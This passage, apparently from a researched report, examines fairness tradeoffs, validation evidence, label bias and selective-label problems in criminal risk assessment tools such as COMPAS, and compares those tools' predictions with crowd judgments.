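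To estimate the downside, they took 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and trained their own model to predict violent rearrest without using race. It ranked people slightly better than COMPAS, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73. They then compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants.

| Constraint | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
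|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Each of these rules would jail 300 of 1,000 defendants. Compared with the single threshold, equalising false positive rates would jail about 42 people in place of 42 others with higher risks, and violent crime would rise by about 7%. But the single threshold would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those not later arrested for violence, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

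These percentages are estimates for an imagined policy in one county, and they depend on the detention rate. The data may also be flawed. By their own description, Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept people who spent two years free without a violent arrest, plus anyone who had a violent arrest within two years. This selection method has the same asymmetry that Barenstein later found in ProPublica's main file. It would inflate the rate of violence, but its effect on the comparison between rules is hard to guess.

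The best objection to relying on calibration and one threshold comes from the same paper. Suppose 20% of Black and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. A malicious designer uses prior arrests to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%. Every score is calibrated and the threshold is the same for everybody, yet the court detains some Black defendants and no white ones. Lenders once did something similar, known as redlining, when they judged applicants only by neighbourhood.

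Corbett-Davies and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had built a risk score this way on purpose, but carelessness about which facts to collect could have the same effect. An auditor cannot detect either from scores and outcomes alone, and has to look at the inputs and check whether the tool uses the available information equally well for each group. Calibration is therefore a seriously limited test of fairness when a tool's maker keeps the formula secret.

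### Is the cost of fairness overstated?

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) disputes estimates of how much fairness constraints reduce public safety. Studies that make these estimates treat less accurate prediction of arrests as a loss to public safety. If arrests overstate offending by Black people, a constraint that lowers their scores may make a model worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crime. Its measured accuracy could then fall without any increase in the number of dangerous people released.

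The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the size of the bias in arrests. As Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge, a fairness constraint could correct too much or too little, and it avoids a tradeoff only if the correction is no larger than that bias. They estimate that Black people receive scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. They say this controls for criminal history, but the variables they list include marital status and custody status and no count of prior arrests, so the estimate may compare people with quite different records. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had also predicted arrests for violent crimes, where they thought biased recording was a smaller problem, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite studies that dispute this.

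Their experiment gives the argument less support than they suggest. They tested models on 1,244 defendants with known two-year outcomes. The ordinary model labelled 35% of Black defendants and 13% of the others high risk. The model constrained to equal rates reached equality by labelling almost no one high risk, only 14 of 621 Black defendants and 9 of 623 others. It wrongly labelled 3 people high risk, against 90 for the ordinary model, but it missed 421 of the 441 people who reoffended, against 231. It was 66% accurate, and labelling everyone low risk would have been 65% accurate.

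A second version, meant to equalize error rates, was less extreme. High-risk labels fell from 431 to 219, wrongful ones fell from 141 to 39, and missed reoffenders rose from 151 to 261. Someone who thinks jail does great harm may well prefer those results. But a court could also reduce wrongful labels by raising the threshold for everyone, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues had suggested. Their comparison held the number of detainees fixed, so it isolated the effect of changing who is detained. The 2026 experiment mixes that effect with a large fall in the number of people labelled high risk.

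Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also make a point that does not depend on biased arrests. They cite Emily Black and colleagues, who found that a prediction problem usually has many equally accurate models, some with smaller disparities than others. An agency might therefore reduce a disparity without losing accuracy, as ordinarily measured, by searching for a better model. This is consistent with the theorems, which rule out equality on every measure but leave plenty of room to improve a tool that falls short of the best available. COMPAS was such a tool, since a standard model with no access to race outperformed it on the Broward data.

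### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden has a more radical response to the conflict. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he lists eleven measures proposed as requirements of fairness and argues that only calibration could be one. If he is right, the theorems don't rule out a fair tool, because a fair tool need not satisfy the other ten.

In his argument, people in two rooms each hold a coin of known bias. An algorithm predicts who will flip heads by giving each person a score equal to the chance that their coin lands heads. Nobody could make a better prediction, and the algorithm doesn't use any information about which room a person is in. It is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone because of their room.

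The numbers for groups A and B above can be used to build such a case. One room holds 500 coins with a 10% chance of heads and 500 with a 50% chance, and another holds 500 at 20% and 500 at 40%. An algorithm predicts heads for every coin with a chance above 30%. The rooms have equal base rates, but their error rates differ, as do their positive predictive values (50% and 40%) and the average scores of coins that land heads (0.43 and 0.33). Hedden's own version violates all ten measures at once. Since a perfectly fair algorithm can violate them, none of them is necessary for fairness.

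I find no gap in that reasoning as far as it goes, and critics have mostly attacked its reach.

According to a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the measures are not necessary for every system, but the argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today, and the measures might still be necessary for some of these. One difference between the coins and defendants favours the critics. A coin's bias is a plain fact that the rooms had no part in producing, whereas a defendant's score is an estimate based on records made by police and courts, who may have treated the groups differently.

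Hedden's claim covers only predictions, so a court could still use a fair prediction unfairly. He also allows that violating a measure may be evidence of unfairness, even though the violation is not itself unfair.

### What unequal errors may reveal

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends error-rate comparisons on that ground. As Hedden describes her position, she looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, and treats a difference between groups as possible evidence of unfairness, without requiring equality. The ratio matters because a false positive may deprive a harmless defendant of their liberty, while a false negative may endanger someone else. If a tool errs towards caution for one group and leniency for another, using it may mean giving less weight to the first group's liberty.

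In ProPublica's counts, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate is 1.6 for Black defendants (45% to 28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%). Chouldechova shows what happens if a court imposes a harsher penalty on everyone labelled higher risk. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, the average penalty is then higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, by the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the two penalties. Suppose defendants labelled higher risk get 30 days in jail and the others get none. Even if the score is calibrated, Black defendants who would not have reoffended spend about six days longer in jail, on average, than their white counterparts.

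The ratio does not measure the weights placed on the errors. In the coin example it is 2.1 in one room and 1.3 in the other, although the algorithm applies the same threshold, and therefore the same weights, in both. False positive rates can also fall for bad reasons. If Broward's police had arrested another 1,640 harmless Black residents and COMPAS had labelled them all low risk, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have dropped from 45% to 23%, level with the white rate, without helping any of the 805 people wrongly labelled higher risk.

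Both examples count against making equal error rates a target, but they are weaker objections to Hellman's claim that a gap in error rates is a reason to investigate. Narayanan similarly holds that fairness measures are at best diagnostics and should never serve as constraints. An investigator might find that an input predicts well for one group and poorly for another. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of stable housing, which might be less predictive of risk for minority defendants. According to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, Hellman argues that designers may lawfully use race to decide which other facts a tool should count. Doing so could reduce errors for the group that suffers most from them, without setting a separate threshold for each race.

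### Changing the decision instead of the score

In *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, Green (2020) argues that the whole debate over measures is too narrow. He interprets the theorems as a conflict between two ideas of equality. Calibration reflects formal equality, which means treating people with similar risks alike. Error rate balance reflects substantive equality, which means seeking similar outcomes across groups. He concludes that formally equal decisions are bound to produce unequal results in an unequal society.

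His most persuasive example is a tool that predicts every new offence correctly, and so meets all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions without conflict. If discrimination in housing, schooling and policing had left Black defendants with a higher rate of offending, the tool would still label a larger share of them high risk and the courts would jail a larger share of them, a disparity that greater accuracy could not reduce.

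The example also weakens his reading, because a perfect tool has equal error rates, both zero, but unequal results. Error rate balance therefore cannot be the same as substantive equality. His conclusion follows more directly from calibration. A group's average calibrated score equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different average scores.

Green proposes changing what courts do with risk. They could respond to a high score with support instead of punishment, detain fewer people before trial, and press governments to reduce the conditions that lead to crime. This would change the consequences of every error in the tables above. If a high score brings help with transport or treatment, a false positive means someone receives help they did not need, and a false negative means someone who needed help goes without it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who defend the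 single threshold, also suggest replacing jail with community supervision for some risky defendants.

However, a judge cannot create a treatment programme at a bail hearing, and few reformers expect courts to stop detaining people altogether in the near future. As long as courts jail some defendants because of what they might do, someone has to predict which defendants pose that risk, and the fairness measures still conflict for that smaller group.

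## Validation studies that compare scores with later arrests

Every fairness measure depends on a count of who reoffended, and most such counts come from validation studies. In the standard design, researchers take people whom a tool scored some years ago, check police or court records for a fixed period after each person was scored, and compare the scores with those records. ProPublica did this in Broward County with a two-year follow-up.

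Design choices can change a validation study's result. A tool's weights partly reflect chance patterns in the people they were fitted to, so the tool usually looks most accurate on that data, and a fair test needs new people. Researchers also have to decide whether to count arrests or only convictions, and how to handle people who go to prison or move away during the study. Someone imprisoned for burglary after six months has little chance to commit a street robbery in the next eighteen. If someone moves to another state and is arrested there, the study may record no arrest.

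Good results in one setting may not carry over to another. When Blomberg and colleagues set out to test COMPAS for the Broward sheriff in 2010, they could find no published study validating it as a predictor of missed court dates or arrests before trial. The county had already been giving the scores to pretrial judges for about two years.

### What the reviews found

*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the literature up to December 2018 and found 11 studies of six pretrial tools. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the AUCs in that review ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) searched for studies of 11 widely used tools and found 36, covering almost 600,000 people. Its main results came from 16 samples that had more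 than 500 people and no tool developer among the researchers, and the AUCs in those samples ranged from 0.57 to 0.75.

Desmarais and colleagues call their findings "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues call theirs "poor to moderate". The reviews cover different tools, but the first review's range of results lies entirely within the second's, so much of the disagreement is over wording. Northpointe's guide would class 0.69 as "modest to moderate", and the UK Ministry of Justice would class it as "acceptable". Across the large samples, reoffenders outscored non-reoffenders in 57 to 75 of every 100 pairs.

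The evidence is also spread unevenly across the tools. Six of the 16 large independent samples were for the LSI-R, a questionnaire that dates from the 1990s, and one was for COMPAS. The LSI-R samples had AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69. Fazel and colleagues found no eligible validation study of any kind for two of the 11 tools, the Indiana Risk Assessment System and the Nonviolent Risk Assessment.

Desmarais and colleagues found that the pretrial tools generally predicted about equally well across racial groups, though in three comparisons they did notably worse for defendants of color. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a review of false positive and false negative rates might have led to a different conclusion. The Broward scores, for example, had almost the same AUC for Black and white defendants but very different error rates.

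The largest gap in this literature is calibration. Only two of the 36 studies reported it, both for Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending. They gave the ratio of expected to observed reoffenders, which should be 1. One study found a ratio of 1.90, meaning the tool predicted 190 reoffenders for every 100 who appeared in the records. The other found 1.30, with a margin of error that included 1. Research on patients leaving forensic psychiatric hospitals has the same gap. Of the 50 studies in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, a 2023 review, 41 reported only the AUC.

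Fazel and colleagues also rated 14 of the 16 samples as having a high risk of bias. Most of the American studies had data only on arrests within one state, some handled unequal follow-up periods badly, and some had too few reoffenders. This rating is a little harsh, since the checklist comes from medicine and the reviewers concede that it may be too strict for crime data. But missing out-of-state arrests is a real fault, because it makes the recorded reoffending rate too low.

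### Developers who test their own tools

Companies and academics who design a tool can earn money from manuals, training and expert testimony, and gain reputation if it does well. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, tested whether these interests affect published results. They gathered 104 samples from 83 studies of nine tools and compared results from the 12 samples studied by a tool's designers with results from the other 92.

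The diagnostic odds ratio divides the odds of a higher-risk label among reoffenders by the odds among everybody else. A ratio of 1 means the tool doesn't distinguish between the two groups. The average was 6.22 in studies by the tools' designers and 3.08 in independent studies. ProPublica's counts for COMPAS give about 3.2 for Black defendants and 3.6 for white defendants. None of the 25 studies whose authors included a designer or translator of the tool disclosed the conflict of interest, although several of the journals required it.

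Earlier reviews disagreed about whether studies by a tool's designers report higher accuracy than other studies. One found that they did for three tools. Two of those tools' designers then reanalysed the evidence, adding unpublished studies, and found no difference. A master's thesis also found no difference, but designers of other risk tools had supervised it. Singh and colleagues criticise both the reanalysis and the thesis for relying on AUCs without a proper statistical test.

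Their comparison has a weakness too. Twenty-one of the independent samples tested the PCL-R, a measure of psychopathic personality not designed to predict crime, and none of the designers' samples did, so some of the gap may come from the choice of tools. Designers may also train their raters better than a busy probation office does, in which case their results are genuine but describe conditions that few courts will match. Either way, a court buying a tool should expect it to perform worse than the developer's study suggests.

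In a 2022 review, Fazel and colleagues found the same tendency and identified two major systems that only their developers had validated, OASys in England and Wales and the Ohio Risk Assessment System. But by its own standard, the review also relies on a developer's result when it describes OxRec as a better-quality tool because of an AUC of 0.76. That figure comes from the 2016 paper that introduced OxRec, and Seena Fazel was its first author. OxRec later lost accuracy when the Dutch probation service adopted it.

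### A weak validation and a strong one

Georgia uses the Child Pornography Offender Risk Tool (CPORT) to help decide which offenders go on its public register, and experts cite its results at sentencing hearings across the United States. The evidence for the tool was very thin, according to *A Widely Used Criminal Justice Algorithm For Assessing Child Pornography Recidivism*, a Scientific American opinion article by the psychologists Nicholas Scurich and Daniel Krauss. The developers built it from the records of 266 offenders who left custody in Ontario between 1993 and 2006. Within five years, 29 of them faced a new charge or conviction for a sexual offence. The developers then validated the tool on 80 more people from Ontario, 12 of whom reoffended.

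Twelve reoffenders are far too few for a precise estimate. If a study with that many reports an AUC of 0.70, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.52 to 0.88, or from barely better than chance to better than any result in the 16 large samples. Fazel and colleagues cite advice that a validation study should include at least 100 people who reoffend. With 100 reoffenders among 500 people, the interval narrows to between 0.64 and 0.76, which is still wide but clearly above chance.

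CPORT scores predicted reoffending when the developers included cases with missing information, but not when they used only complete cases. Independent studies did little to resolve this discrepancy. One from Spain included six reoffenders and lacked some information in 97% of its cases.

Researchers at the US federal probation office later tested CPORT on 5,700 people released from federal custody between 2010 and 2016. About 5%, or around 285 people, were arrested for a new sexual offence within five years. The researchers found "mediocre prediction", well short of the developers' figures, and the office decided not to use the tool to set supervision levels. The developers still consider the tool defensible. Scurich and Krauss had already published a critique of CPORT, so they are hardly neutral, but their argument relies mostly on sample sizes, which anyone can check.

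A much better study, the UK Ministry of Justice's *Revalidation* (Craik, Han and colleagues, 2024), tested the tools that prisons and probation services use in England and Wales. Its main sample was 81,258 people who started a community sentence or left custody on licence in the second half of 2018. The researchers followed each person for two years, then allowed about two more for slow cases to get through the courts. Forty-five percent had a proven reoffence, meaning one that ended in a conviction or a formal caution.

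They also accounted for people whose follow-up ended early. Instead of the AUC, they used Harrell's C-index, which is interpreted the same way but compares two people only over the time when both could have reoffended. If someone went to prison for burglary after six months without committing any violence, the violence analysis still used those six months. For each tool, they checked calibration as well as ranking, overall and by age, sex, ethnicity and disability. The table gives four of the results, with predicted rates calculated from the published differences.

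| Tool and outcome | Predicted rate | Actual rate | C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGRS3, any reoffence | 48.9% | 45.1% | 0.74 |
| RSR SNSV (brief version), serious non-sexual violence | 1.57% | 1.62% | 0.76 |
| OSP/C, contact sexual offence | 1.05% | 2.16% | 0.68 |
| OSP/I, offence involving indecent images of children | 0.84% | 1.50% | 0.86 |

The two sexual offence tools apply only to men with a history of sexual offending. OSP/I ranks those men by risk better than the other three tools in the table rank their own populations, so it would look like the best of the four if only the AUC were reported. However, it predicts little more than half of the offences that occur.

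The ministry applies the label "well calibrated" generously, whenever the actual odds of reoffending are within about 25% of the predicted odds. It gave one tool this label after the tool predicted that 50% of people would reoffend and 45% did. OGRS3 ignores how long a person has already gone without reoffending, which is not a problem on the first day of supervision. But when the researchers applied it to everyone under supervision on a single day in June 2018, many of them months or years into their sentences, it overestimated reoffending in the high-risk band by 17 percentage points. Officials had developed a replacement in 2009 that takes offence-free time into account, but never introduced it because of pressure on resources.

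The study's authors worked for the ministry that built the tools, and one of them, Philip Howard, had developed several, so the study was not independent. They still reported a C-index of 0.676 for OSP/C, lower than the 0.763 in a 2021 paper that Howard co-wrote, although the older figure used a slightly different form of the score. Their study was more informative than many independent ones because they used a large sample, reported a full set of measures and were willing to publish disappointing results, though independence is still a useful safeguard.

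Even a sample of 81,258 people includes few reoffenders when the offence is rare and the group is small. The C-index for OSP/C among men of mixed ethnicity was 0.36, which taken literally means that the tool tended to score men who reoffended lower than men who did not. But that figure is based on only 153 men, three of whom reoffended.

### What the newest studies add

In 2021 the British prime minister asked the Ministry of Justice whether police records could help probation officers predict serious violence. In *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues (2025) compared three types of model using more than 1,500 variables on 274,811 people. They found that records of misconduct in prison and new ways of summarising criminal history could improve the current tools, but that data from two local police forces added nothing significant.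 The police data covered only 8.7% of the people in the study, so this is weak evidence about police records in general.

Serious violence was also rare, recorded for 4.5% of the men and 1.9% of the women. The researchers stress that nobody can predict such an offence with high certainty, and that a model can only show that some people are more likely than others to commit one.

Tools outside the big government systems are harder to assess. In *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) found that developers' validation reports for tools used by police forces, where they exist at all, are rarely public. They also discuss DASH, a domestic abuse questionnaire designed to guide a conversation with the victim. Police now use the resulting grade to decide who gets specialist help, but in one study officers' grades predicted further abuse little better than chance.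 Because nobody had thought of DASH as a prediction tool, it had not gone through the checks that such a tool would normally face.

*External validation of a risk assessment tool (OxRec) of violent reoffending* (Dickson, Short and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of OxRec on people who left English prisons between 2008 and 2021. The test measures calibration as well as ranking. Seena Fazel, who helped develop OxRec, co-wrote the paper, so England will still need an independent test.

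### When arrests stand in for offences

The 2024 revalidation found that the brief version of the serious violence tool was accurate overall, but underestimated the reoffending rate by 0.96 percentage points for Black people and 1.22 points for people of mixed ethnicity. These gaps are large when the average rate is only 1.6%. The study cannot establish whether the tool is too lenient towards both groups, because it counted only offences that ended in a conviction or caution. If police and courts pursue members of these groups more readily for the same conduct, raising their scores would build that difference into the tool.

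Label bias can mislead a validation study. Suppose, for example, that two groups offend at the same rate and each offender commits one offence.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Offenders | 300 (30%) | 300 (30%) |
| Share of offences that lead to an arrest | 50% | 70% |
| People with a recorded arrest | 150 (15%) | 210 (21%) |

If two groups behave identically but 15% of group A and 21% of group B are later arrested, a tool that gives everyone their group's arrest rate as a score is perfectly calibrated to arrests. It would pass the revalidation's calibration checks, both overall and for each group, even though judges would see scores that wrongly rate group B as 40% more dangerous. A larger sample would not help, because it would only measure the two arrest rates more precisely.

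Offenses that don't lead to an arrest also distort the error rates. In group A, 850 people have no recorded arrest, but 150 of them (18%) did offend. In group B, 90 of the 790 people with no recorded arrest (11%) did. If the tool labels some of these offenders higher risk, they count as false positives in a validation study, even though the label was right.

To measure how far this happens, researchers need records of offences that did not lead to an arrest. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, used reports that police in 16 American states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each report describes the incident and the offender, whether or not police arrested anyone. The researchers kept about 3.5 million violent incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white.

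| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

If arrests for violence understate offending by Black people more than offending by white people, a tool trained on those arrests will tend to underestimate Black defendants' risk relative to that of white defendants, which is the opposite of what many critics of risk scores would expect.

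Most of the gap comes from where people live. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, and in 54% in the Nashville area, where 57% were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for about half of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white offender, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide rate for Black offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into investigating crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

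The figures cover only crimes that police knew about, which makes the arrest rates too high, and some police departments may not report incidents that end without an arrest. The researchers tried to isolate the effect of race with a regression, but the estimate changed in size and direction depending on which incidents they included. They warn against reading it as the effect of race and say that these records alone are not enough to correct a risk score.

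The study undermines the common assumption that violent arrests are a nearly unbiased measure of violent crime. It also complicates Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's argument that lowering Black defendants' scores could bring the scores closer to true offending rates. For drug and traffic offences, where police choose whom to stop, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest. A tool that predicts "any new arrest" combines these offences with violent ones, and the direction of its overall bias depends on the mix.

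### Why more data can make a score worse

Label bias also undermines the usual advice to give a model all the available information. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that an extra input can improve predictions of arrest while making predictions of crime worse.

Suppose two people each have seven past arrests. One lives where 70% of offences lead to an arrest, and so has probably committed about 10 offences. The other lives where 50% do, and so has probably committed about 14. Suppose also that the number of offences each commits over the next few years is halfway between their past total and an average of six.

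| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 7 | 7 |
| Past offences | 10 | 14 |
| Future offences | 8 | 10 |
| Future arrests | 5.6 | 5.0 |

Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but the first lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood and will commit fewer offences. A model that uses neighbourhood data will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, and so rank the less frequent offender as the higher risk. Using only the arrest record, a model would score the two the same, which is still wrong about their offending but less so.

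Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. For models in which the extra input has a linear effect, designers should leave it out if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is associated with more arrests but less crime, or with fewer arrests but more crime. Anyone with the data can check the association with arrests, but estimating the association with crime requires an assumption because nobody observes all crime.

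A study of 25,918 felony cases from a large American county compared two models using real arrests and simulated offending. One model used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The simpler model predicted offending better when the simulation assumed that people from heavily policed districts offended less than others with the same age and record. The fuller model predicted better when the simulation assumed that they offended sufficiently more. The researchers could not determine from real arrest data which assumption was right.

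In one medical case, researchers could measure the outcome they cared about. Some American health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs, as a stand-in for how ill they will be. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained one model to predict costs from 150 variables and another from only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. When they checked both models against later chronic illness, the smaller model identified more of the sickest patients, whatever the programme's size, and selected more Black patients.

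Courts have no test that detects crime the way a blood test detects disease. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample where that is possible, and otherwise testing a tool under a wide range of assumptions about offending. Another option is to predict something that the authorities record better, such as whether a defendant turns up to court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that studies of missed court dates deserve more trust than studies of reoffending, because the result does not depend on how many police officers work in an area.

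This is a good reason to trust appearance scores more, but it does not help a judge who is worried about violence. The record also does not show whether a defendant who missed a date fled the state or could not get time off work.

### The people whom courts never released

All these studies also face the problem of selective labels, because nobody can see what detained people would have done if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that field validations rarely discuss how such gaps in the data might distort their results.

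Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, with the same age, charge and record. The judge talks to them, notices things that the files leave out, and detains 40. Of the 60 released, 12 reoffend, a rate of 20%. If the judge assesses people well, the 40 detained were more dangerous. Suppose 20 of them, or 50%, would have reoffended if released. The true rate for all 100 is then 32%.

A validation study includes only the 60 who were released. If the tool gives people with this record a 20% risk, the study will find it perfectly calibrated. If a court trusts the score and releases all 100, 32 will reoffend, 12 more than the court expected.

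The size of the error depends on how accurate the judge's impressions are. If they were worthless, the detained defendants would be no more dangerous than those released, and the 20% figure would be correct. If they were misleading, the true rate would be below 20%. Researchers therefore cannot correct for selective labels without knowing something about how well judges predict, which is often what they are trying to find out.

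This problem has less effect on studies of people leaving prison, because most prisoners get out eventually. But these studies measure the risk that people pose after a prison term, which may differ from the risk they would have posed without one. A judge choosing between prison and probation also needs to know the risk without a prison term.

The easiest remedy is to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same record. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac's 2024 study of a sentencing tool in Virginia assigned each detained person the reoffending rate of released people with the same score. In the example, this method assigns a rate of 20% to the missing 40 and gets the answer wrong. The method works only if judges' decisions about people with the same record are unrelated to risk.

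A better method uses differences in leniency between judges in courts that assign cases at random. Suppose a second judge gets another 100 defendants with the same record.

| | Defendants | Released | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 100 | 60 | 12 |
| Lenient judge | 100 | 90 | 25 |

Because defendants were assigned to judges at random, the two groups should be alike on average, even in ways that no file records. The lenient judge released 30 more people than the strict judge, and 13 more reoffended. The additional people therefore reoffended at a rate of about 43%, more than twice the 20% rate among those the strict judge released. This is direct evidence that the strict judge was detaining riskier people, and it doesn't depend on knowing what the judge noticed.

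Many courts cannot meet the conditions this method requires. Cases must be assigned randomly, and lawyers must not be able to steer them towards a favourite judge. Judges must also roughly agree on who is riskier. If the lenient judge would release some people whom the strict judge would detain, but also detain some whom the strict judge would release, the 13 extra reoffenders no longer correspond to 30 extra releases. Real studies need thousands of cases to measure such differences reliably. The lenient judge also detained ten people, and nobody can tell from the data whether they would have reoffended if released. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this method in their 2018 study of bail in New York, then tried several assumptions about the defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained.

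Researchers can calculate bounds instead of guessing. With the strict judge's data alone, anywhere from none to all of the 40 detained people might have reoffended if released, so the true rate lies between 12% and 52%. That range is certain but too wide to be of much use. The lenient judge's data leave only ten outcomes unknown and narrow the range to between 25% and 35%. Random assignment allows researchers to apply that range to the strict judge's defendants as well.

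The remaining approach is to assume a reoffending rate for the detained people and vary it. If they would have reoffended at the same rate as those released, the overall rate is 20%. At twice the rate it is 28%, and at two and a half times it is the true 32%. These calculations don't identify the correct multiple, but they show how far the assumption of equal rates would have to be from the truth to change a decision. If the court releases people whose risk is below 30%, the 20% rate among released defendants supports releasing everyone in the example. That conclusion fails if the detained people are more than 2.25 times as risky as the others. The lenient judge's data can't show whether they are, because those data only place the overall rate between 25% and 35%, and 30% is in the middle of that range.

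## Predictions by algorithms, lay people and judges compared

For decades most researchers assumed that even a moderately accurate tool would predict arrests better than the people it advises. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in a 1954 book that statistical prediction almost always beats unguided human judgment. In Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, the psychologist John Monahan says dozens of later studies proved him right. A 2018 experiment with COMPAS seemed to contradict Meehl's claim.

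### Online workers against COMPAS

Julia Dressel, then an undergraduate at Dartmouth College, and the computer scientist Hany Farid drew 1,000 defendants at random from ProPublica's Broward file. They recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants, covering age, sex, current charge and its seriousness, and earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned after each answer whether they were right. They earned $1, plus a $5 bonus for accuracy above 65%.

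Twenty people judged each defendant. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that their majority vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS, a difference that is not statistically significant. The participants' errors differed significantly between Black and white defendants, as the software's did.

The vote makes the participants look more accurate than they were individually. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed the answers and found that individual accuracy ranged from 38% to 80% and averaged 62%. A defendant usually faces one judge, so 62% is the fairer figure to compare with COMPAS's accuracy.

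Bansak also treated the share of participants who answered yes as the crowd's estimate of a defendant's risk. These estimates were poorly calibrated and overconfident, and two statistical models given the same facts did much better. The crowd did badly partly because participants were asked for a yes or no, not a probability. If twenty people each put someone's risk at 60%, all twenty would answer yes and the crowd's estimate would be 100%.

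Simple models produced a more damaging result for COMPAS than the crowd did. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that a model Dressel and Farid fitted to seven facts about each defendant was 66.6% accurate on the Broward data, against 65.4% for COMPAS. A model with only two inputs, age and the number of prior convictions, had almost the same accuracy as the seven-input model.

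All these figures come from the file in which Barenstein later found 998 reoffenders who should have been excluded. Including them makes COMPAS look more useful than it was. In the original file, marking everyone low risk would be right 55% of the time, and COMPAS does about 10 percentage points better. With the 998 people removed, marking everyone low risk is right 64% of the time, and COMPAS about 66%.

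### The objections

The company, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that Dressel and Farid were wrong to describe COMPAS as using 137 inputs, because most of the items assess a person's needs and only six go into the risk score. The correction is fair, but it makes the two-variable result easier to believe, because it is less surprising that two inputs can predict as well as six than as well as 137.

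The company also suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested their two-variable model on the same people they had fitted it to, which would exaggerate its accuracy. A later experiment makes that an unlikely explanation for the model's accuracy. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) fitted a similar model to the other 6,214 defendants in the file, using the facts the participants saw. It was 68% accurate on the original 1,000 defendants, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

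Finally, equivant said that the findings supported COMPAS, since pooling many people's judgments is known to work well and COMPAS had matched the pool. Matching a crowd of twenty is hard, but COMPAS also did no better than a formula with two inputs, which is not a strong competitor.

Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who had no ties to the company, raised a better objection in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*. They pointed out that the descriptions contained almost nothing except known predictors of crime. A real case file may also cover the defendant's family, job, health and finances, along with a victim's statement, and the reader has to work out what matters. The feedback then trained participants as they went along, whereas judges rarely learn how their predictions turned out. They also doubted that the participants were novices, since the advertisement was headed "Predicting Crime"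 and nobody had asked about their backgrounds.

### Why the result changed in 2020

Lin and colleagues tested several of these objections. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people, who chose from a scale of 30 probabilities instead of answering yes or no. They randomly chose which participants got feedback. Some predicted any new arrest for the same 1,000 Broward defendants, and others predicted a violent arrest, which was much rarer. In the table, a stated probability above 50% counts as a prediction of arrest.

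| Accuracy | Any arrest | Violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 48% | 11% |
| Participants with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Lin and colleagues' model | 68% | 89% |
| Marking everyone low risk | 52% | 89% |

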